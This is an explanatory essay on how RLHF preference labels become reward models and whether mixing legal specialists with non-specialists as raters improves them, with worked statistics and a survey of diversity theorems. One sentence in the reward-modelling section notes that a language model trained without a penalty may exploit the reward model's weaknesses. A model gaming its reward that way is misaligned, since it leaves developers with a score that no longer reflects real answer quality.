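# Training reward models on preference labels from raters of different disciplines

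## How preference labels become a reward model, and who supplies them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeller") reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. That record is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to build a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If no rater notices a certain kind of mistake, the labels don't mark it as a mistake, and the reward model can't learn to recognize it.

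The choice of rater pool, the group from which the raters come, matters a good deal. For legal questions, a developer could hire only specialists, people trained in the field the prompt concerns, or a mixed panel of specialists and non-specialists, who might be members of the public or experts in another field. Specialists alone are the natural default. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, half of them in law. All ten had struggled over whom to recruit. They generally saw experts as the gold standard, but cost and time kept most of them from using experts regularly. The argument for a mixed panel is that lawyers can overlook things, such as whether someone without legal training can follow an answer and act on it. Experiments that vary only the raters' discipline appear to be rare, so most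 of the evidence on whether mixing improves a reward model is indirect.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit. Answer A states the legal deadline correctly, but in dense prose. Answer B gives plain, practical advice (write to the landlord, attach photographs, keep a copy) but omits the deadline. Neither answer is better in every respect. A lawyer may well pick A, because missing the deadline could cost the tenant the money. A non-lawyer may pick B, either because they don't realise there is a deadline or because they gave up on A halfway through.

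### From comparisons to scores

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. ("Policy" is the technical word for the language model's way of choosing its output.)

Developers collect comparisons because comparing is easier than writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that qualities such as politeness or tone rarely have a single correct response for a rater to write, but people can readily choose between two drafts. Most tenants, for example, could say which of two answers about deposits they would rather receive, even though few could write a good one.

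The second step turns these choices into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers and d for the gap between them, r(A) − r(B). Then:

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average over all the labels:

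loss = −ln P(the answer that the rater actually chose)

With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater picks B. With a gap of 3, the predicted probability of A rises to 95%, and the two losses become 0.05 and 3.05. (The difference between them always equals the gap.) A large gap therefore lowers the average loss only if raters choose A nearly every time.

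Two features of the formula matter for the choice of raters. First, it uses only the differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. Second, the formula has no term for the rater. When a developer trains on labels pooled from several kinds of rater, with no record of who gave which, a single set of scores has to fit them all.

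A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. It computes this score from features of the prompt and the answer. Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest version, where the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. If the only two features are "states the deadline" and "uses plain language", and A has only the first while B has only the second, then A's score minus B's is the weight on deadlines minus the weight on plain language. Lawyers who keep choosing answers like A push the weight on deadlines up. If the raters never notice deadlines, their labels carry no direct information about that weight. It could even turn out negative if answers with deadlines also tend to contain legal jargon that these raters dislike. Real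 reward models have thousands of features without such convenient names, but their weights depend on what raters respond to in the same way.

In the third step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and that without the penalty the language model may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. A reward model that scores B above A will shift the language model towards practical answers without deadlines, even on prompts no rater saw. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert stresses how many things a single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the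 rater's psychology and culture, and the interface the rater used.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They still depend on the same labels, and therefore on the same raters.

### Four ways in which raters differ

A lawyer and a tenant may disagree about A and B for several reasons. They may differ in knowledge, because the lawyer knows that the law sets a deadline and the tenant does not. They may differ in purpose, with the lawyer checking the text for errors and the tenant deciding what to do next, and telling the tenant about the deadline would not remove that difference. They may differ in values, for instance over whether a chatbot should encourage people to challenge their landlords. Or one of them may have paid less attention, perhaps late in a long shift, and picked the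 shorter answer.

Lapses of attention, gaps in knowledge and differences in values call for different responses. Random lapses of attention largely cancel out as more labels come in. A gap in knowledge that runs through the whole pool is a shared bias, an error that the members of a group make in the same direction, so adding a thousand more non-lawyers who have never heard of the deadline would only repeat it. A difference in values may not involve an error at all, and the developer then has to decide whose values should count.

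Existing classifications divide disagreement slightly differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) builds on an older scheme with three sources: ambiguity in the text, unclear guidelines, and differences in raters' background knowledge or understanding of the task. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble. Their "error" includes good-faith mistakes from fatigue and shortcuts such as judging by keywords, which is roughly what attention means here, and their "subjectivity" covers values, beliefs and opinions. They have no separate category for missing expertise, which would probably fall under "identity", their term for labels from the wrong kind of rater for the job.

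Discipline mainly concerns knowledge and purpose, whereas much of the research on "diverse" raters concerns demographics and values. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, list 24 datasets that record something about the individual raters, usually age, gender, ethnicity, level of education or political leaning, and in a few cases personality or moral values. None records the rater's field of training. This is partly because the survey concentrates on subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where a law degree has no obvious relevance. But *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found a similar pattern. In that survey, 33 datasets reported the raters' age and 33 reported their gender, while only 10 reported profession, income or another indicator of socio-economic status. An exception is *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how language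 researchers describe their raters, which codes expertise separately from socio-demographics and has a category for pools of mixed expertise.

The philosophical literature has a similar emphasis. González Barman and colleagues argue that more varied raters would make RLHF both fairer and more accurate. They mention background knowledge but focus mostly on social, cultural and political differences. They also worry that raters may prefer concise, simple answers to scientific questions even when the simplicity misleads, a concern that applies directly to the tenant. Adding raters of other ages or nationalities would not obviously fix that. So a finding that demographic diversity changes a reward model shows that the make-up of the rater pool can matter, but it is weak evidence about whether differences in discipline, such as between lawyers and non-lawyers, matter too.

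Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, which helps in deciding who is qualified to judge. Raters may merely extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system should behave. If the evidence concerns a plain fact, Coyne thinks designers should favour raters with the relevant expertise and may even exclude the rest. If it concerns what a community believes or prefers, a representative sample is enough, and its members need no special qualification.

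Asking raters "Which answer is better?" combines different kinds of judgment. A lawyer can judge whether answer A gives the right deadline, but whether tenants find it readable depends on the tenants. Coyne recommends splitting the labelling task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters for each. Having a mixed panel give one overall verdict is cruder, though it still brings both kinds of judgment into the data.

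### Inter-rater agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual check on labels is inter-rater agreement, or how often raters give the same label. Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who choose at random between two answers will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 pairs and agree on 70 of them. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

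The correction depends on how chance agreement is defined. If both raters choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs, and the analyst records each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right", chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The same 70 agreements then give a kappa of only about 0.06. Kappas from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

A more basic limitation of agreement is that raters can all make the same mistake. If ten non-lawyers prefer B because none of them knows about the deadline, they agree perfectly. Harvey and colleagues argue that raters can agree while systematically misreading the concept, so agreement is at best a sign of reliability (whether the measurement would come out the same again) and says little about validity (whether it measures the right thing). They add that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preferences.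 Coyne would use it only where raters are aiming at a common standard, whether the facts or the designers' wishes. High agreement should not be expected where raters represent a varied population.

A less common check is to give the same rater the same item twice. This helps separate inattention from real differences between people, since differences in training or values between raters can't explain why one rater contradicts their own earlier label. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive measured this kind of consistency, so in most datasets nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from inattention.

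### The labellers behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known public account of a rater pool, and it describes the raters in unusual detail. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each.

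OpenAI screened the candidates partly for agreement with its researchers. The researchers flagged sensitive text and ranked sets of answers themselves, then measured how closely each candidate matched them, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also scored the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. When a panel is meant to mix disciplines, such screening can exclude the differences in judgment that non-specialists might have contributed, because a candidate who consistently favours answers the researchers ranked lower looks like a poor rater.

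The contractors who passed the screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not been screened agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55, but the conversion is rough because the interface allowed ties.

Ouyang and colleagues do not report what the contractors had studied. Nineteen contractors answered a survey about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and level of education. Nearly 90% of the respondents had an undergraduate or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. OpenAI generally told the contractors to skip comparisons for which they lacked the expertise, which works only if they recognise that they lack it. The instructions for the final evaluations named legal advice as a high-stakes area, where truthfulness should take priority over helpfulness. But B contains nothing false,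 and a contractor who had never heard of the deadline would have had no reason to skip the comparison or mark B down. InstructGPT shows that a developer can train successfully on a pool of non-specialists, at least for general prompts, but it does not test whether adding specialists would have helped.

Later developers have said less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what companies disclose, found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. AI systems also supply many labels, which perform about as well as human ones in academic experiments. The leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though, and rarely show outsiders their instructions to raters.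 Very few developers of open models release human preference data and explain how they collected it.

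## Theoretical reasons why a mixed panel could judge better than specialists alone

Developers rarely say who their raters are, so much of the case for a mixed panel rests on theory. Lawyers and non-lawyers may make different mistakes, which would partly cancel when their ratings are averaged. They may also be good at judging different qualities of an answer. Some philosophers argue more broadly that people in different positions each hold part of the relevant knowledge. None of the works discussed here involved training a reward model on labels from different disciplines. They describe the conditions under which mixing would help, but don't establish whether lawyers and tenants meet them.

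### Different errors

Suppose each answer has a true quality, and a rater's score equals that quality plus an error that averages zero over many answers. Real preference labels are choices rather than scores, which matters later. The variance of the errors, which is the average squared error, measures how large they tend to be. Two raters' errors have a correlation of 1 if they always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated.

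Take n raters whose errors all have variance v, with correlation c between any two of them. The variance of the sum of their errors is n variances of v plus n(n − 1) covariances of cv, one for each ordered pair of raters. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

If v is 1 for a single lawyer, averaging the ratings of five lawyers with unrelated errors would reduce the variance to 0.2. But lawyers have had similar training and may well misjudge the same answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five lawyers' ratings reduces the variance only to 0.68, and adding more lawyers can't bring it below 0.6.

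A mixed panel might replace two of the lawyers with non-lawyers, who are worse judges individually (variance 1.5). Suppose the correlation is 0.6 within each group but only 0.1 between the groups. The individual variances sum to 3 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. The covariances are 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 among the lawyers, 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8 among the non-lawyers and 12 × 0.1 × √1.5 = 1.47 between the groups. The variance of the panel's average is therefore 12.87 / 25 = 0.51. The mixed panel is more accurate than the all-lawyer panel, even though each non-lawyer is less accurate than the lawyer they replaced.

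This depends heavily on the correlation between the groups. If it is also 0.6, the variance of the mixed panel is 0.81, which is higher than the variance for five lawyers. The two panels break even when the correlation between the groups is about 0.38.

Shared bias is the other danger. If the non-lawyers all overrate a certain kind of answer by 1 point, two of them on a panel of five raise the average by 0.4. That adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the panel's squared error, bringing it to 0.67 and cancelling almost all of the gain. The table gives the expected squared error for every split of the five places.

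| Non-lawyers among the five | Correlation 0.1 between groups | Correlation 0.1, and non-lawyers share a bias of 1 | Correlation 0.6 between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.02 |

Adding one non-lawyer brings most of the available gain. It risks little of the harm, because the damage from a bias common to non-lawyers grows with the square of their share of the panel. Given these numbers, a cautious developer would start with a small minority of non-lawyers.

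So far we have assumed that the lawyers have no bias, which favors them. Suppose instead that they overrate dense but correct answers by 0.5, while non-lawyers underrate the same answers by 0.75. In a panel of three lawyers and two non-lawyers, the biases cancel exactly and the squared error is 0.51, compared with 0.93 for five lawyers. A bias among non-lawyers is therefore not always a reason to leave them out, because the lawyers may be biased in the opposite direction.

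All these correlations and biases are invented. Measuring them would require scores from both groups for the same answers and a trustworthy measure of the answers' true quality, which is hard to get. The small panel is also a simplification. Where each comparison has only one rater, as most of InstructGPT's did, any averaging happens across similar comparisons during training. The same calculation then applies roughly, but with a very large number of raters. As that number grows, the variance approaches 0.60 for lawyers alone and 0.42 for a pool with three lawyers to every two non-lawyers.

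### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page has popularised a related result, the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for any set of numerical estimates of a true value:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their mean. The equation follows from algebra and needs no assumptions about people. In the panel above, replacing two lawyers raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.2 and the expected diversity from 0.32 to 0.69. Diversity rises more than error, so the panel improves.

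More diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, explains that both terms on the right of the equation depend on the same estimates, so changing one generally changes the other. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, a lawyer gives it 8 and a tenant gives it 5. The average is 6.5. If the tenant gives it 2 instead, the diversity quadruples, but the average falls to 5 and its squared error also quadruples. Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong, since a crowd can also be very diverse and very wrong. But Romaniega acknowledges that Page makes the point correctly elsewhere. In the book *The Diversity Bonus*, Page writes that picking the most diverse group "makes even less sense" than picking the most accurate individuals.

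So according to the theorem, adding raters who disagree with the lawyers helps only if the added disagreement is larger than the loss in average accuracy.

### "Diversity trumps ability"

Page's better-known result, with the economist Lu Hong, concerns searching for a solution. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, consider a problem with many possible solutions, such as designs for an engine, of which exactly one is best. A problem solver starts from some solution and looks for improvements until stuck. In a group, the next member can then carry on from that point, and the group stops only when nobody can improve the solution further. Hong and Page make four assumptions:

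- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on from it.
- A single solver has the highest average performance.

They then draw solvers at random from the population, with repeats allowed. With probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger draw. This is because a large enough random group almost certainly includes, for each dead end, a solver who can get the others past it, so the group finds the best solution. In a large enough draw, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck wherever that solver does. Hong and Page describe the exact copies as an artefact of the simple version with finitely many solutions; in their general version, the top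 performers are merely similar.

They also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, by trying three step lengths of at most 12. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53 on average, and groups of the ten best reached 92.56. With groups of twenty, the gap was smaller, with averages of 94.72 and 93.78. However, the solvers hardly differed in ability. In a typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Lawyers and tenants could differ much more in their ability to judge a point of law.

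In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticizes both the theorem and the simulation. She first gives a counterexample with three solvers and four solutions, two of them equally good, in which the whole group does no better than its best member. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial. If there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver. The theorem then only shows that all six together beat copies of one, and an employer choosing among real applicants can't make copies. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible. They did worse than the median random group, so on this view the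 benefit came from randomness.

The replies have mostly defended the simulation. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, thinks Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019) have adequately answered the charge about randomness. Part of the dispute is about how to measure diversity. Hong and Page compare step lengths position by position, so a solver that tries steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one that tries 9, 5 and 6. Singer measures how much of the range of search methods a group's members cover together, which seems closer to the intuitive idea of diversity.

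Defending the simulation does not answer the objection that the theorem is trivial, and Romaniega takes that objection further. If one member of the diverse group can make just one solution worse, and a disagreement between two members ends the search, then a less diverse but more able group does better. A non-specialist who prefers the answer without the deadline is that kind of member. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, concludes more moderately that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

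Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction held when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same group worked on an abstract statistical problem. The legal deadline looks more like the statistical problem, because a person either knows the rule or has to guess.

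### Choosing between two answers

Hong and Page's theorem does not support mixing raters for preference labels, because a rater chooses between two answers. Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, proved that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. The assumptions require every solver to fail from some starting point, which with two options means that every solver gets stuck at the worse one. But they also require at least one solver who can move from the worse option to the better one.

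The older mathematics of voting does apply to two options, and it shows that adding raters can help or hurt. If raters judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows when each has a better than even chance of picking the right answer, and less reliable when each has a worse than even chance. For example, if each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time in a group of five and about 2% of the time in a group of 101. Non-lawyers who find deadlines off-putting could easily be right less than half the time on some comparisons and well over half the time on others.

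Duijf built a model of diversity and expertise in such choices. It contains 13 or 17 sources of evidence, some more reliable than others. Each person consults five sources and follows the majority. The expert team consists of the nine people who are individually most likely to be right, and the diverse team consists of nine people whose sources overlap as little as possible. In the version closest to preference labelling, where the members simply vote, expert teams did better when the sources were right 55% or 60% of the time on average, and slightly better at 65%. Diverse teams did better at 70% and 75%.

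The experts consulted largely the same sources, which weakened their team. Two experts disagreed at most 25% of the time, and voting made the team at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. The expert team still beat the diverse team when each expert was more than about 8 percentage points more likely to be right than a member of the diverse team. Letting the teams share their evidence instead of only voting made surprisingly little difference to which team won.

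This suggests that diversity helps most when the problem is fairly easy or everyone in the pool is competent. Adding a housing adviser to a panel of lawyers would therefore probably help more than adding someone who knows nothing about tenancies. But Duijf's diverse team is not quite a mixed panel of specialists and non-specialists, and the model assumes that one of the two options is correct. That assumption is doubtful for the tenant's two answers, since one is correct but dense and the other is practical but incomplete.

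Duijf also cites simulations by Keuschnigg and Ganser (2017) in which diversity mattered mainly when groups averaged numerical estimates, and much less when they voted. If that holds for raters, the variance calculation above probably overstates how much mixing disciplines would help when labels record only which response a rater chose.

### Different criteria

A good answer to the tenant has to be correct, understandable and usable, whereas in the arguments so far quality was a single thing that everyone tried to estimate. Lawyers and non-lawyers are not equally able to observe these three qualities. A non-lawyer can observe whether an answer is understandable and usable, but a lawyer would have to predict it.

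This is also a reason to expect a low correlation between the groups' errors. If lawyers mostly go wrong by misjudging clarity and non-lawyers by missing legal mistakes, their errors have different causes. Two groups of lawyers from different firms would not have this advantage, and two groups of non-lawyers of different ages might not either.

The case for a mixed panel is even stronger if the groups judge separate things. Suppose that quality is the sum of correctness and clarity. Each lawyer's error variance of 1 consists of 0.2 for correctness and 0.8 for clarity, and each non-lawyer's 1.5 consists of 1.3 for correctness and 0.2 for clarity. Three lawyers score only correctness and two non-lawyers score only clarity. Errors again have a correlation of 0.6 within each group and none between groups. The two averages then have error variances of 0.15 and 0.16, so the combined score has an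 error variance of 0.31. When the same five people gave overall verdicts, it was 0.51, because an overall verdict mixes each group's good judgments with its poor ones. These inputs are also invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on their exact values.

Some empirical evidence supports splitting the task. Coyne cites work by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which labels for separate aspects of an answer outperformed overall labels. This supports asking raters separate questions, but it isn't evidence for using raters from different disciplines.

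A developer could instead tell the lawyers to rate clarity, which would be cheaper than recruiting a second group and might work well. Many lawyers explain the law to clients every day, and some of them must be better at spotting a confusing paragraph than the average crowdworker. If a lawyer prefers dense answers only because nobody mentioned readability, an instruction should fix that.

An instruction can't remove what the lawyer already knows, though. Someone who has used the phrase "statutory limitation period" for twenty years may not notice that it needs explaining. González Barman and colleagues argue something similar about the people who write instructions for raters: a homogeneous group can try to adopt other perspectives, but only within the limits of what it can conceive, which depend partly on its members' experience. Their argument is philosophical, and the size of the effect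 for lawyers would have to be measured. The natural test would be to ask lawyers to predict which of two answers non-lawyers will understand better, then check the predictions.

The reply is also much weaker in the other direction, because no instruction will enable a tenant to notice a missing deadline unless the developer also supplies the correct rule. Non-lawyers can even misjudge clarity, since they may think they have understood an answer when they haven't. A developer could ask them to write down what they would do next and have a lawyer check it. A paid rater with a degree may also not be a good stand-in for a worried tenant. The case for different criteria therefore supports using raters who resemble the eventual users, rather than anyone without a law degree.

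### Social epistemology

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how groups and institutions produce knowledge. González Barman and colleagues take three ideas from it to argue for more varied raters. One is that knowledge is often distributed. In their example, an organisation that wants to list its strengths and weaknesses will get a richer and more reliable picture from staff at every level than from top management alone, because nobody knows the whole organisation.

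Another idea is that comparing viewpoints exposes blind spots. Their example is close to a mixture of disciplines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they write, it took experts from outside medicine and epidemiology, including social scientists and managers of retirement homes, to reveal an excessive focus on health and questionable assumptions in the modelling. The last idea is that a person's social position affects what they notice. Primatologists long emphasised the role of males in social hierarchies, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

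These examples show outsiders noticing what specialists had missed, but they are weaker as analogies for preference labelling. The social scientists and the women in primatology could give reasons, and the specialists could examine those reasons and change their minds. A rater who picks an answer gives no reason, and a developer who pools the labels will not know which raters were tenants. If ninety lawyers prefer one answer and ten tenants prefer the other, the tenants may have found a real problem, but the developer cannot distinguish their labels from those of ten careless lawyers.

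González Barman and colleagues seem aware of this. They want feedback formats that preserve disagreement, and suggest platforms on which raters discuss and revise their evaluations, for instance over several rounds, as in the Delphi method. Their argument is therefore stronger for a panel that deliberates than for a mixed pool of raters who label separately, which is how most preference data is collected.

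González Barman and colleagues also concede that accuracy and reliability may suffer if raters lack expertise in the domain. They propose giving more weight to raters with relevant expertise and a record of trustworthiness, perhaps using reputation systems, peer review or formal qualifications. But however an algorithm sets these weights, they will reduce the influence of the people the developer hired to judge clarity if they apply to overall verdicts and depend on legal qualifications. The paper does say that credibility should be relative to the task, which implies a different weight for each criterion. The lawyer would then count for more on the deadline, and the tenant on whether the explanation makes sense.

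### What the raters are for

How strongly all these arguments apply depends on why the developer is asking raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and the case for a mixed panel is weakest when their role is to extend the designers' own judgment. Coyne regards worries about diversity as misplaced there, since the best raters are those who would decide as the designers would. But the designers may themselves want to follow an outside standard, such as what the law requires or what tenants can understand, and then they should choose raters who can tell whether a response meets it.

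The arithmetic of errors applies most directly when raters supply evidence about facts. Specialists are the default for plain facts, but a mixed panel can still help with less obvious ones. Coyne draws on the idea that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can anticipate how a decision will harm them. A tenant who has been evicted, for example, may see that following a piece of advice would provoke the landlord. For this purpose the pool needs a wide range of people, but it does not have to match the population's proportions.

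Proportions do matter if the evidence concerns what a community thinks or prefers. Coyne also advises against reducing the raters' answers to a majority verdict in that case, because the designers want to know how views are distributed. If 60% of tenants prefer a formal tone, recording only that tenants prefer formality leaves out the 40% who don't.

Any authority raters have comes from being a random sample of the public, so legal training doesn't entitle a rater to an extra vote. A panel that is 60% lawyers would be hard to defend on this basis, however accurate its judgments were.

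Arguments about diversity often shift from one of these purposes to another. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns about this in research on science. It distinguishes egalitarian diversity, the kind in Hong and Page's model, from representative diversity and other kinds, because each has its own rationale. A developer could not, for example, use the variance calculation to show that raters should mirror the population, or appeal to democratic legitimacy to show that tenants will spot errors.

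Unclear instructions can cause the same confusion among raters. Coyne points out that someone told to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. In a mixed panel, how raters interpret the question could depend on their profession. Lawyers might treat it as a request for expert evidence, while tenants might simply say which answer they like. Part of the difference between their labels would then come from interpreting the question differently rather than from legal training.

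Coyne's recommendation to split the task and choose raters for each part would avoid much of this, but it leaves open how much each part should count. Coyne acknowledges this and notes that any single reward signal already contains some weighting. In a pooled panel that gives overall verdicts, the weighting depends on whom the developer hired. Replacing one lawyer with one tenant will probably make clarity count for more relative to correctness, although neither the law nor the needs of tenants have changed. How to weigh a missing deadline against a readable explanation is partly a value judgment, and a developer who chooses the mix of raters by price or availability makes that judgment unintentionally.

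## What one reward model does with labels from different kinds of rater

Pooling labels from lawyers and non-lawyers doesn't always produce a sensible compromise between them. The reward model can give a lower score to the answer that the panel scored higher on average, because each label records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much.

### How pooling can reverse a ranking

In the earlier tenant example, answer A states the deadline in dense prose, and answer B gives plain advice but omits the deadline. Suppose 30% of the raters are lawyers, who score A 4 points above B, and 70% are non-lawyers, who score B 1 point above A. The average gap is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points in favour of A.

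The developer never sees these scores, only choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lawyer chooses A 98.2% of the time and a non-lawyer 26.9% of the time. A's share of the pooled labels is

0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483

so A wins only 48% of the comparisons. A single reward model fits that figure best with a gap of −0.07, which puts B first. Collecting more labels from the same panel would only measure the 48% more precisely.

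The reversal happens because the formula flattens out at large gaps. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 73%, while increasing it from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.97%. The lawyers already choose A nearly every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their labels. Even if they thought B infinitely bad, A would win only 49% of the pooled comparisons.

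| Lawyers in the panel | Average gap (A − B) | Comparisons that A wins | Gap in the pooled reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.5 | 34% | −0.66 |
| 20% | 0 | 41% | −0.36 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 48% | −0.07 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 55% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 63% | 0.51 |

The average favours A once lawyers make up more than 20% of the panel, but the pooled model favours A only once they make up about 32%. Other groups can lose out in the same way. If most of the panel were lawyers with a mild preference for A, and a few tenants found A impossible to follow, pooling would hide the tenants' complaint.

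All of this assumes that a point means as much to a lawyer as to a non-lawyer, which choices alone can't establish. A gap of 4 means that lawyers choose A 98% of the time, but that could be because the deadline matters enormously or because lawyers label carefully. If the non-lawyers were in a hurry, a true gap of 2 might show up in their choices as a gap of 1. The average would then be 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2, or −0.2, and the pooled model would have the order right.

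### Why the average?

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for aiming at the average. It divides people into types, each with its own scores, and looks for a single policy to serve them all. A developer needs a single policy if the chatbot can't tell which type of person is asking, and may want one anyway if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

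The argument starts from the fact that adding 10 to all of the lawyers' scores would change none of their choices, so it shouldn't change which answer the policy favours. Many ways of combining scores fail this test. Say the lawyers give A a 4 and B a 0, while the non-lawyers give A a 2 and B a 3. A rule that ranks answers by their lowest score from any group puts A first, by 2 to 0. Add 10 to both of the lawyers' scores and the same rule puts B first, by 3 to 2, although no one's preferences have changed. An average passes the test because the extra points raise A and B equally.

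Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores (plus a constant) pass. They then give every person equal weight, arguing that any other weighting would need a strong justification.

Equal weight can mean equal weight for each rater or for each user. If lawyers are 30% of the panel but 1% of the people who ask about deposits, weighting by users gives 0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.95, and B wins easily. The theorem doesn't determine which weighting to use, and Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of aggregation as partly a social and policy question.

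The average also suits differences in values better than differences in knowledge. Non-lawyers who prefer B because they have never heard of the deadline would probably change their scores if told about it. Averaging their scores with the lawyers' mixes informed judgments with uninformed ones, which may not be what the developer or the tenant wants. For a mixed panel, the average reward is a reasonable target mainly where the groups know the relevant facts and still disagree.

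### More than two answers

When a prompt has several answers, training on pooled labels ranks them by the Borda count from voting theory, which is the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work and prove it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons. They say similar conclusions hold for RLHF with a reward model.

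The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In one of their examples, two equally common types of rater score three answers. One type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the best average, 5 against 4.5 and 4. Pooled training ranks it first if the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset. If that share rises to 4%, the first answer takes the lead, even with unlimited data, because it has more opportunities to beat the third.

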